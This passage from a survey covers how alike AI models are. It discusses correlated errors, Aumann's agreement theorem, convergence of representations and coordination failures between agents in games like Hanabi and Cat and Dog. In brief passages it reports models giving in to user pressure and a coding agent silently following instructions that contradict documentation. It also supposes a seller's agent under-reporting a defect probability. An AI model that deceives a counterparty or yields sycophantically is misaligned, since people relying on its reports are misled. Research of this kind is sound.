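Each model is 80% accurate overall, and on any given question, learning whether one model was right gives no further information about the other. Yet they agree on 76% of the yes/no questions, more than the 68% that the simple formula predicts. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25, which makes the models seem alike.

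Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters for real models. They took the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used and added question difficulty to the null model, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It estimates the probability that model j gets question i right as

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If θⱼ and aᵢ are both 1, the model has an 84% chance of answering correctly when dᵢ = 0 and a 50% chance on a harder question with dᵢ = −1.

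After estimating these numbers, the researchers subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two models tend to do better than predicted on the same questions and worse on the same questions, their results are correlated beyond what ability and difficulty explain.

Most models looked strongly correlated when the researchers treated all questions as equally difficult. The correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards once they let difficulty vary, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

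Their main analysis estimated a separate difficulty for each answer option, including the wrong ones. If most models choose the same wrong answer, this method can attribute their agreement to how tempting that answer is, and so discount some of the matching wrong answers that Kim and colleagues counted as evidence of similarity.

Goel and colleagues had found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why similarity rose with accuracy. This is consistent with Jo and colleagues' result, because difficulty could explain much of the overall agreement without explaining that trend.

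### How a monoculture can hide itself

Adjusting for difficulty creates another problem, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a study fails on a question because they all learned the same mistake, the question will appear hard, and researchers will attribute the error to its difficulty instead of to the models.

To demonstrate this, Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM. These probably have similar designs and training data, but they showed almost no correlation after the adjustment. The OpenAI models began to look correlated as the researchers added models from other companies. Some of these got questions right that the OpenAI models got wrong, so the method no longer treated those questions as hard for everyone.

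They found the same effect with 40 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The forests looked unrelated when analysed by themselves, but their correlation appeared once the researchers added other kinds of model, including 25 artificial ones that succeeded at random. Similarity is therefore harder to detect when the models in a study are more alike.

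Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement by assuming hidden features of the questions that, once known, make the AI models look independent. They label each question with the list of models that get it right. The label already contains every model's result, so one model's result adds no information about another's. They then prove that, as a null model becomes flexible enough to fit the data, the correlations it leaves unexplained shrink to zero.

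Such labels would be useless as an explanation, but the theorem means that the data alone cannot establish whether there is a monoculture. Researchers have to decide which similarities to treat as ordinary, and should check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices. Jo and colleagues did this for both leaderboards. They could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or too similar for the test to work. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained. The clusters matched who had built the models and how, so the researchers concluded that there was some monoculture among them.

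The right baseline also depends on why someone is asking. In the example with easy and hard questions, each model is wrong on 20% of the test, and both are wrong on 8%. If someone uses the second model to check the first, it will also be wrong on 40% of the first model's errors, rather than the 20% that the simple formula predicts. For that person, it doesn't matter whether difficulty or shared training caused the overlap. Similarly, separately written computer programs can fail on the same difficult inputs.

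The cause matters for reducing the overlap. If models fail together because they learned from the same mistaken web page, better data might help, but a different training set may make little difference if the question is difficult for any system.

### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers cannot compare models' errors on them and must measure similarity another way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and analysed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

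Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, models most often answered that time is a river.

Models also repeated themselves. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the model's 50 answers was above 0.8. A model could repeat itself this much and still differ from all the others. *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a Copenhagen study of 27 models, also measures the variety within each model's answers, but its results cannot show how much the models differ from one another.

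The high similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though they present this only as a guide to the scale. Most of those pairs were answers to different requests, so the two answers would have had little in common whoever wrote them.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Typical pairs still had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of pairs, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of repetition. Much of the similarity therefore came from answering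 the same request in a similar format.

Some of the effect remained in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, where 61.2% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8 for similarity, about two to three times the share among answers with different ideas. But that test compared answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models resemble one another.

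The river metaphor is clearer evidence of similarity between models. Schaeffer and colleagues found it in 80.5% of the answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and in 90.2% of the answers they obtained from Jiang and colleagues' data. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned the metaphor from human writing. Researchers would need people's answers to the same request to find out whether models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

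### Comparing models with human readers

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided that problem by using existing highlights. Readers on a text-highlighting website had marked passages in 120 web documents for their own purposes. The researchers asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences in the same documents by importance, and kept each model's top 20%. To make the comparison fair, they randomly selected the same number of sentences from those each reader had marked.

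The median document had 70 sentences, so each model or reader selected 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared 8.7. Some overlap is expected because people and models may both favour sentences of a certain length or near the start of a document. The researchers estimated this overlap by replacing the selected sentences with others of similar length and position. Subtracting it left 0.6 shared sentences for the readers and 2.8 for the two models.

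That pair of models was unusually similar. The researchers report agreement beyond the expected overlap as a fraction of the sentences selected. The median was 0.093 across all 153 pairs of models and 0.040 for readers, or about 1.3 sentences against 0.6 on a document of median length. In 28 pairs, the models agreed less than readers did. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as readers did. Newer models agreed more, with a median of 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models.

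Some of the gap could arise because the models all had the same instruction, while the readers had their own reasons for highlighting. It could also arise because the researchers used each model's top choices but a random sample of each reader's. When they selected the models' sentences in the same way as the readers', the gap halved but did not disappear. However, older sentence-selection algorithms showed almost no agreement with one another beyond the expected overlap, so giving machines the same task is not enough to make them agree.

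Models may also agree because they predict what an average reader would choose. When the researchers predicted one reader's choices from the other readers' marks, they got about 0.8 sentences right beyond the expected overlap. The best model got 0.7. Two models that both follow average taste will agree more than two people with their own interests, even if neither model has unusual preferences. The study is therefore good evidence that models vary less than individual readers on this task, but weaker evidence that they share preferences people lack.

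### Where models still differ

Models can give the same default answers and still behave differently in longer conversations. For *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all answers, and 27 models gave it at least once. The most common word changed with the language of the request, and was "cat" in Japanese and Polish. When Parikh asked for a tree, 94% of the answers were "oak". People have favourite answers too, so asking them the same questions would help show how unusual this agreement is.

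In another test, Parikh put 38 models under social pressure. In one conversation, the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. Newer models gave in less often, but their responses differed by company. Anthropic's models more often named the user's feelings, warned of the consequences and offered an alternative. Google's models referred to their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model. OpenAI's models gave fewer warnings and said less about feelings.

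Some differences affected what the systems did as well as how they spoke. Parikh tested coding agents with instructions that contradicted the documentation in the user's own files. Over six replies each, OpenAI's Codex always went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did. Six replies are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but such a sharp split would be unlikely if the agents behaved alike. Zhang and colleagues found that models also set different priorities when values conflict.

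The best-supported finding is that models make many of the same factual errors, at least on multiple-choice tests. A second model is therefore likely to miss more of the first model's errors than it would if their errors were independent. Estimates of how much of this overlap comes from the models rather than the questions depend on the null model used. Models also share many default phrases and ideas, but they differ in how they interact with people. Whether those defaults are narrower than the human range remains uncertain, because few studies compare them with a good sample of human answers.

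## Would better informed or more capable systems come to agree?

Two AI systems may disagree only because each has seen part of the evidence, or because neither reasons well enough to draw the right conclusion from it. If so, more data and better reasoning should lead them to agree, and divergence would be temporary. The strongest support for this view is a theorem about ideal reasoners.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns to every possible state of the world before seeing any evidence. A posterior is the probability the person assigns to the event after using Bayes' rule to update the prior on the evidence. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it,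 each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen quite different evidence and neither reveals it.

### Two agents and a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.3, and two agents consider these equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, then estimates the probability that the coin favours heads. Bayes' rule is simplest with odds:

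new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the coin favours heads / probability if it favours tails)

Agent A sees heads, so its odds become 1 × 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, a probability of 0.7. Agent B sees tails, so its odds become 3/7, a probability of 0.3. They tell each other these probabilities. Because each knows the other's prior, A can work out that B saw tails, and B that A saw heads. The two results cancel, since 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, and both agents move to a probability of 0.5.

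Now suppose B had begun at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Seeing tails lowers its odds to 4 × 3/7, a probability of about 0.63. After the exchange, the tosses cancel as before, so each agent returns to its own starting probability.

| | Before tossing | After its own toss | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same prior: A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Same prior: B** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Different priors: A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
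| **Different priors: B** | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 |

When the agents had different priors, sharing evidence widened the gap between them from 0.07 to 0.3. They had looked similar before sharing only because their tosses happened to offset their priors.

The proof of the theorem uses the common prior only at its last step. Let P be the smallest set of possible states that is common knowledge between the agents. A's evidence divides P into groups of states that A cannot tell apart, and A's posterior is the same number, q1, in every group. The probability of the event across the whole of P must therefore be q1. The same reasoning for B gives q2. If both agents use the same prior, q1 and q2 are the same probability, so q1 = q2. If their priors differ, q1 and q2 are different quantities and need not be equal.

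Common knowledge is also a stricter condition than it looks. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely cases, in which an event is true in cases 1 and 4. One person, A, can tell only whether the case is among the first two or the last two. The other, B, can tell only whether it is case 4. In case 1, A's posterior probability for the event is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, but the two still differ. The posteriors are not common knowledge, because B cannot rule out case 3, in which A would not know B's posterior.

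A and B reach agreement if they announce their numbers. When B announces 1/3, A learns that B has ruled out case 4. If the true case were 3, A would then drop to 0. Since A still announces 1/2, B also rules out case 3 and moves to 1/2.

One exchange of estimates may not be enough for two agents to agree when neither knows how much evidence the other has. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss land heads and someone who has seen three heads in four tosses would both give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, so a person who hears "2/3" can't tell which evidence the other has seen. The theorem implies that if the two keep updating and reporting their estimates, the estimates will eventually match.

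### Do separately trained models share a prior?

In the undated draft *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg argues that different language models do not share a prior, even if they trained on the same text. The nearest thing a model has to a prior is its parameters, because they determine how it will respond to any evidence in its prompt. Those parameters depend on the model's design, random seed and fine-tuning as well as its training data, so only copies of the same model have the same parameters.

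Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments with random seeds support this. Their models started with almost the same predictions and trained on the same text, but finished with different predictions. Ideal Bayesian reasoners with a common prior would have finished with the same predictions, whatever order they read the text in.

A defender of convergence can reply that priors need only be close, and that shared data bring them close. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and the larger models in the seed experiments slowly became more alike after their early divergence. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats a common prior as a matter of degree. For two agents with priors p and q, the distance between them is

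ν = Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

where the sum runs over all possible states s. Identical priors give 0, and priors with nothing in common give 2. The agents that began at 0.5 and 0.8 are |0.5 − 0.8| + |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.6 apart.

Such a gap matters less as evidence accumulates. If two agents see the same evidence and agree on how likely each hypothesis makes it, Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' odds by the same number. B's odds started four times as high as A's and stay four times as high. But after five more heads than tails, both agents' odds have grown by a factor of (7/3)^5, or about 69, which gives probabilities of 0.986 for A and 0.996 for B. The reply therefore works well for questions with plentiful evidence. It is weakest for unusual cases, where separately trained models differ most.

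Konigsberg thinks the theorem fails for the more basic reason that language models do not have beliefs. They assign probabilities to sequences of words, so "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" may be a likely sentence without being the model's estimate of anything. A model may also give contradictory answers when a question is rephrased, which a Bayesian reasoner would not do. Two models that disagree about the weather do so because they are different functions, not because they have made different observations of the sky. Konigsberg therefore concludes that their disagreement is evidence about the models and not about the world.

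The argument shows that Aumann's theorem cannot guarantee agreement between language models, but its conclusion about evidence goes too far. Thermometers have no beliefs either, but if two give different readings in the same room, at least one is wrong. Training data also contain observations about the world, and a model trained on a medical trial may have useful information that another lacks. Konigsberg accepts that disagreement between models can indicate a difficult or ambiguous question.

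### How much communication agreement takes

Even agents with a common prior might need an impossibly long conversation. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), began with that conjecture and ended up rejecting it. He studied agents that take turns reporting their current estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1, and update after each report. To bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most on the order of

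1 / (δε²)

messages. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, that is 1,000 messages multiplied by some constant, and halving the gap would take four times as many. The formula does not include the amount the agents know, so two agents with a library each need no more messages than two with a page each. Messages of only two bits are enough.

Ideal reasoners respond to each other far more than people do. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. After telling Bob her number, Alice should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, because he will fully account for the evidence behind hers. An ideal reasoner also can't predict whether its own estimate will rise or fall, because if it could, it would already have changed the estimate. The estimates therefore behave like a random walk, as Nayebi describes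 it. A walk with steps of size ε takes about 1/ε² steps to get from 0 to 1.

Calculating those updates is much harder than sending the messages. Aaronson designed a method for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical. He still concludes that complexity is not the main obstacle to agreement, and that the common prior is the assumption to give up. He finds no good reason why all people should start from the same prior.

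Agreement also does not make the agents right. Suppose two agents each see a different fair coin toss and estimate the probability that the two results match. Each gives 0.5 whatever it saw, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although together they have the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agents who reach agreement will be accurate if their information meets a condition called "rectangle substitutes". Roughly, this means that one agent's information is less useful to somebody who already has the other's. The opposite is true in the coin example, where each result is useful only to somebody who has the other.

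Agents that need to act together may tell each other which action they expect to be best, instead of exchanging probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that can be solved with little communication.

Nayebi extends the analysis to N agents that must agree on M tasks and do not start with a common prior. Each task has an objective, a function that gives every possible state a score, and the agents must come within ε of one another on the score they expect. Nayebi proves that for some tasks and priors, every method of communicating needs at least on the order of

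M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Going from two agents with one task to ten agents with 20 tasks raises MN² from 4 to 2,000, so the minimum becomes 500 times as large. More capable agents cannot avoid this cost by thinking harder, because the bound counts what they have to send.

The cost can rise further when priors differ. For methods in which each bit changes beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents first establish a common prior in a particular way, the minimum in the worst case is on the order of

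M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]

Here D is the number of possible states in each task, and ν is the distance between priors. D can be enormous, since 30 yes/no features give about a billion states. If ν is 0, the term with D disappears. Bringing models' priors closer together could therefore greatly reduce communication, even without making the models identical.

Nayebi also gives an algorithm for agents that start with different priors. They exchange messages until their remaining beliefs could have come from a single prior, then continue from that prior. This works only if the messages keep ruling out possible states. In the coin example, once the agents that began at 0.5 and 0.8 both know the two tosses, more messages would not rule out any more states.

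For two agents with limited computing power, one task, a common prior and a permitted gap of 0.5, the number of calculation steps in Nayebi's bound is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe. But that is an upper limit for one method, and a better method might be much faster. Nayebi does prove that methods based on random sampling can need exponentially many samples, using an example in which the priors differ over an extremely rare event. These results are strongest as a warning against trying to agree on everything. Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

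### Learning from the same evidence

Agents might also come to agree without talking, by observing the same things for long enough. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this, known as the merging of opinions. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it with two agents who have different priors and watch the same stream of data indefinitely. Under one condition on the priors, the probabilities the two agents give to all future events become arbitrarily close.

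The condition is absolute continuity, which means that the agents must agree on what events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). The agents that began at 0.5 and 0.8 meet this condition, and their probabilities moved closer together as heads accumulated. An agent that began at 0 would never move, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

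Agents can fail the condition without being obviously stubborn. Suppose one is certain that a coin is exactly fair, and another spreads its prior evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. If the coin is fair, both will eventually give the next toss about a 50% chance of heads. But the first agent is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half, while the second gives that, like any other exact share, a probability of zero. No number of tosses will change either view. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) stresses that merging requires agreement about all future events, including ones like the long-run share, which makes it stronger than agreement about the next observation.

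The agents must also agree on how evidence relates to the truth. Suppose two agents each give a new drug a 50% chance of working, and read a report that it works. One believes the source is right 80% of the time. The other believes it is biased and right only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the first agent moves to 80% and the second to 20%. After three such reports, if each agent treats them as independent, they reach about 98.5% and 1.5%. Both agents expect the source to keep issuing favourable reports, but each report increases their disagreement about whether the drug works.

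More evidence does not always reduce disagreement, even among ideal reasoners. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) describes earlier work in which even vanishingly small uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave agents in large disagreement in the long run. It also proves that Bayesian agents can move apart on every aspect of a question at the same time.

These theorems suggest that developers can bring AI models closer to agreement by giving them more of the same evidence and training them to judge sources by the same standards. But models see a finite amount of data, and the theorem gives no rate at which opinions merge. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so some convergence is already happening. This includes convergence on wrong answers, which good evidence would not produce.

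### Do capable models represent the world in the same way?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a broader form of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. An AI model turns each input into lists of numbers, called representations, before it produces an answer. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one model is trained on images and another on text, because all the data comes from the same world.

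To test this, the researchers gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They checked whether items close together in one model's representations were also close together in the other's. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean that every item had the same nearest neighbours in both models. The researchers left open whether that was a strong match with some noise or a weak match.

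Later work has supported part of the hypothesis. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris, 2025) describes a way to translate one text model's representations into another's without matching pairs of texts, which would be very difficult if the two had little structure in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that the usual similarity scores rise with network size. Once the scores were corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models still tended to agree on which items were close to one another. As with correlated errors, the measured similarity depends on the null model.

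Two systems with identical representations could still make different decisions. Retraining only the last layer of a network leaves its earlier representations unchanged but can reverse its answers. Two self-driving cars could represent the road, the traffic and the ambulance identically, and one could still pull left while the other pulled right. Konigsberg makes a similar point about language models, whose internal representations can track whether a statement is true while fine-tuning leads them to output something else. Similar representations may help models learn from each other or help researchers compare them, but researchers still have to test what the models do.

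### Differences that evidence does not settle

Evidence is most useful when the systems disagree about a fact, as in the maze task, where the full map would settle the disagreement. Harder factual questions may require much more evidence, and for some there may never be enough.

When agents need a convention, they can know all the relevant facts and still not know what to do. Predicting each other may not help. If each car in the ambulance case expects the other to stay on its current side and switches to match it, they will swap sides and still block the road. A shared rule would solve the problem, but somebody has to choose it first.

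Value priorities can produce different decisions from the same probability. Suppose two moderation systems agree that a post has a 30% chance of being harmful. If leaving up a harmful post costs H, and removing a harmless one costs F, a system that minimises expected cost should remove the post when its probability of harm, p, satisfies

p > F / (F + H)

A system that considers leaving up a harmful post four times as bad as removing a harmless one will remove any post with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, including this one. A system that considers the two mistakes equally bad will remove only posts above 50%, so it will keep this one. Better evidence might move the probability for this post above 50% or below 20%, and then both systems would make the same decision. But it would not change how each system weighs the two mistakes, so they would disagree again on the next post that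 fell between the two thresholds.

Nayebi's model has the same limit, although he presents it as a model of agreement on values. Its objectives are fixed functions, and the agents have to agree on how well each one will be met. Two agents could agree perfectly on the expected scores for privacy and helpfulness and still disagree about how much privacy to give up for a more helpful answer.

Evidence also does not align the interests of different principals. Suppose the agents trading steel both know that a load is worth $100,000 to the buyer and $80,000 to the seller. Any price in between would benefit both firms, but the deal can still fail if they disagree about a fair split.

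Conflicting interests can also prevent agreement about the facts. Aumann explains that when two people tell each other their posteriors, those posteriors become common knowledge only if the two trust each other. If the seller's agent knows that the steel may be defective, it has a reason to report a lower probability of a defect than it believes. The buyer's agent then cannot treat that report as honest, however well both agents reason.

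## When does divergence stop AI agents from working together?

Two AI agents can share a goal, know all the rules and still fail because each wrongly predicts what the other will do. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Strangers can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

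Now suppose one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. If both players choose at random among the nine better levers, they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 points on average. Two strangers do best to choose the 0.9-point lever, because both can see that it is the odd one out, and they score 0.9 points if they both choose it.

Agents don't learn this from self-play, a common training method in which one program controls both players and improves them together. One developer's agents might settle on the fourth lever and always earn 1 point, while another's settle on the seventh and do equally well. Researchers test how well such agents work together through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In the lever game, self-play agents failed completely in cross-play. Hu and colleagues study how to build agents that succeed with unfamiliar partners on the first attempt,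 a problem known as zero-shot coordination.

### Hanabi with strangers

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. The players try to build a stack in each of five colours, in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints, which tell a partner which cards are a certain colour or number, so good players give hints extra meanings. For example, "this card is blue" might also mean "play it now".

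Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs, because each pair had developed a private code. For example, one agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

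These codes are arbitrary because the rules treat all the colours alike. Swapping the red and blue cards would leave the game unchanged, so the swap is called a symmetry of the game. Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. One agent may see red where its partner sees green, so a code that gives red a special meaning stops working.

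| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard, which encouraged the agents to rely on the hints' literal meaning. All four methods did about equally well with training partners, so a developer who tested agents only in self-play would have missed the difference.

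Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on symmetries the researchers have identified. One agent learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling the colours does not disrupt that convention. The method also works best when the partner's developer uses it too, so the developers still have to agree on a training method.

The researchers also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but it suggests that removing arbitrary codes helps agents work with people, not just with other agents. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

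### The cat, the dog and the light bulb

Language models might coordinate more easily because they have all learned from human writing and may already share many conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games. In one, Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which from the other side of a wall.

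Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

Removing the wall guarantees the pair 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice uses the light instead, the result depends on the probability p that she and Bob give it the same meaning:

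expected score = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A guess earns more than 5 on average only if p is above 0.75. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so for two strangers with no reason to favour either, p is 0.5. A guess then earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it chose "on means cat" because turning on the light was an action and cat was the first option. GPT-5.2 decided that "on means dog" was the natural convention, since a light can serve as a warning. Both reasons were plausible, but the game failed because they led to opposite choices.

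Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that could play both Alice and Bob. These programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with themselves, but −0.51 when paired with programs by other models. Many programs put the animals and the states of the light in order, then matched them. Some paired cat, which comes first alphabetically, with "on", while others paired it with "off" because computers usually represent off as 0 and on as 1. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

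Copies of the same model could also fail to coordinate. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself because it always used the same code, but Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with its own copy. The researchers then told models that their partner was an identical copy, which should help a model with a consistent preference. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from 75%. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

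More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. The researchers asked three recent models to play Alice 100 times at each level of reasoning effort, and recorded how often they removed the wall:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

But GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. With more reasoning, it more often concluded that its partner would share its convention.

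More capable models did not reliably do better either. Qwen3-14B, a small model, usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. The instructions explained cross-play and asked the models to aim for high cross-play scores, so the models had reason to doubt that their partner would understand the signal. One small game can't show how well these models coordinate in general, but it shows that a model can be good at other tasks and still rely on a signal its partner may not understand.

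### A shared text of principles

Developers could avoid many of these failures by giving their agents the same general advice, which Hayler and colleagues call a "coordination-friendly definition". All the developers whose agents might meet would have to share this text, unlike a model specification, which is specific to one company.

The researchers' first version tells agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It tells them to ask whether a different signal would have worked equally well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. These instructions don't mention cats, dogs or lights, but they lead Alice to remove the wall.

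They tested every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, including each model with itself, in five games of Cat and Dog. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the text, but every pairing averaged exactly 5 with it. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was less reliable.

The advice can also stop agents from developing useful conventions. In a ten-round game with similar payoffs, always choosing the safe option earns 50 points. If Alice signals in the first round and Bob guesses wrong, they lose 10 points, but both learn what the signal meant. If they keep that meaning, nine correct guesses bring their total to 80. When paired with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the advice and exactly 50 with it. GPT-5.2's average fell from 82.7 to 50.

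The text can even make agents abandon a convention they already share. In another game, the models' programs almost always matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order, and averaged 9.53 points out of 10 when playing with programs by other models. With the text, they averaged 7.10, less than the 8 they could have earned if all had taken the safe option.

Some tasks require two agents to do different things, so there is no safe option that both can choose. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. Waiting usually works with human drivers, who take the initiative, but two cars that follow the same cautious rule can block each other. In a similar game, two agents must cross a fragile bridge without both standing on it for too long. With the text, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast caused fewer disastrous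 collapses but failed more often overall, in 30% of games instead of 14%, because they waited for each other.

An automated search produced a shorter text that advises agents to choose actions that make sense under several interpretations. This text improved Grok 4.1 Fast's scores further, but neither text helped models in a simplified version of Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues would rather agents be too cautious than too confident in a shared convention. That makes sense when agents meet once and a misunderstanding does a lot of damage, but losing half the possible score is a large loss for agents that will work together for months.

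### When agents have different ideas of fairness

In Cat and Dog, both players want the same thing and neither cares what the light means, but agents acting for different principals may care a great deal about which arrangement they choose. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargaining problems, in which several agreements would benefit both sides but each side prefers a different one.

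Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent must choose the same delivery schedule or lose the deal. Using the payoffs from one of Stastny and colleagues' games, their choices lead to these gains:

| | Supplier's agent chooses early | Supplier's agent chooses late |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent chooses early** | Buyer 4, supplier 1 | Buyer 0, supplier 0 |
| **Buyer's agent chooses late** | Buyer 0, supplier 0 | Buyer 2, supplier 2 |

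An agent can choose between agreements with a welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for everyone together. A utilitarian function adds up the gains, so early delivery scores higher, with a total of 5 against 4. An egalitarian function counts only the smallest gain, so late delivery scores higher, with 2 against 1. The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the gains. Both schedules then score 4, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them scores higher, because the average gains of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5.

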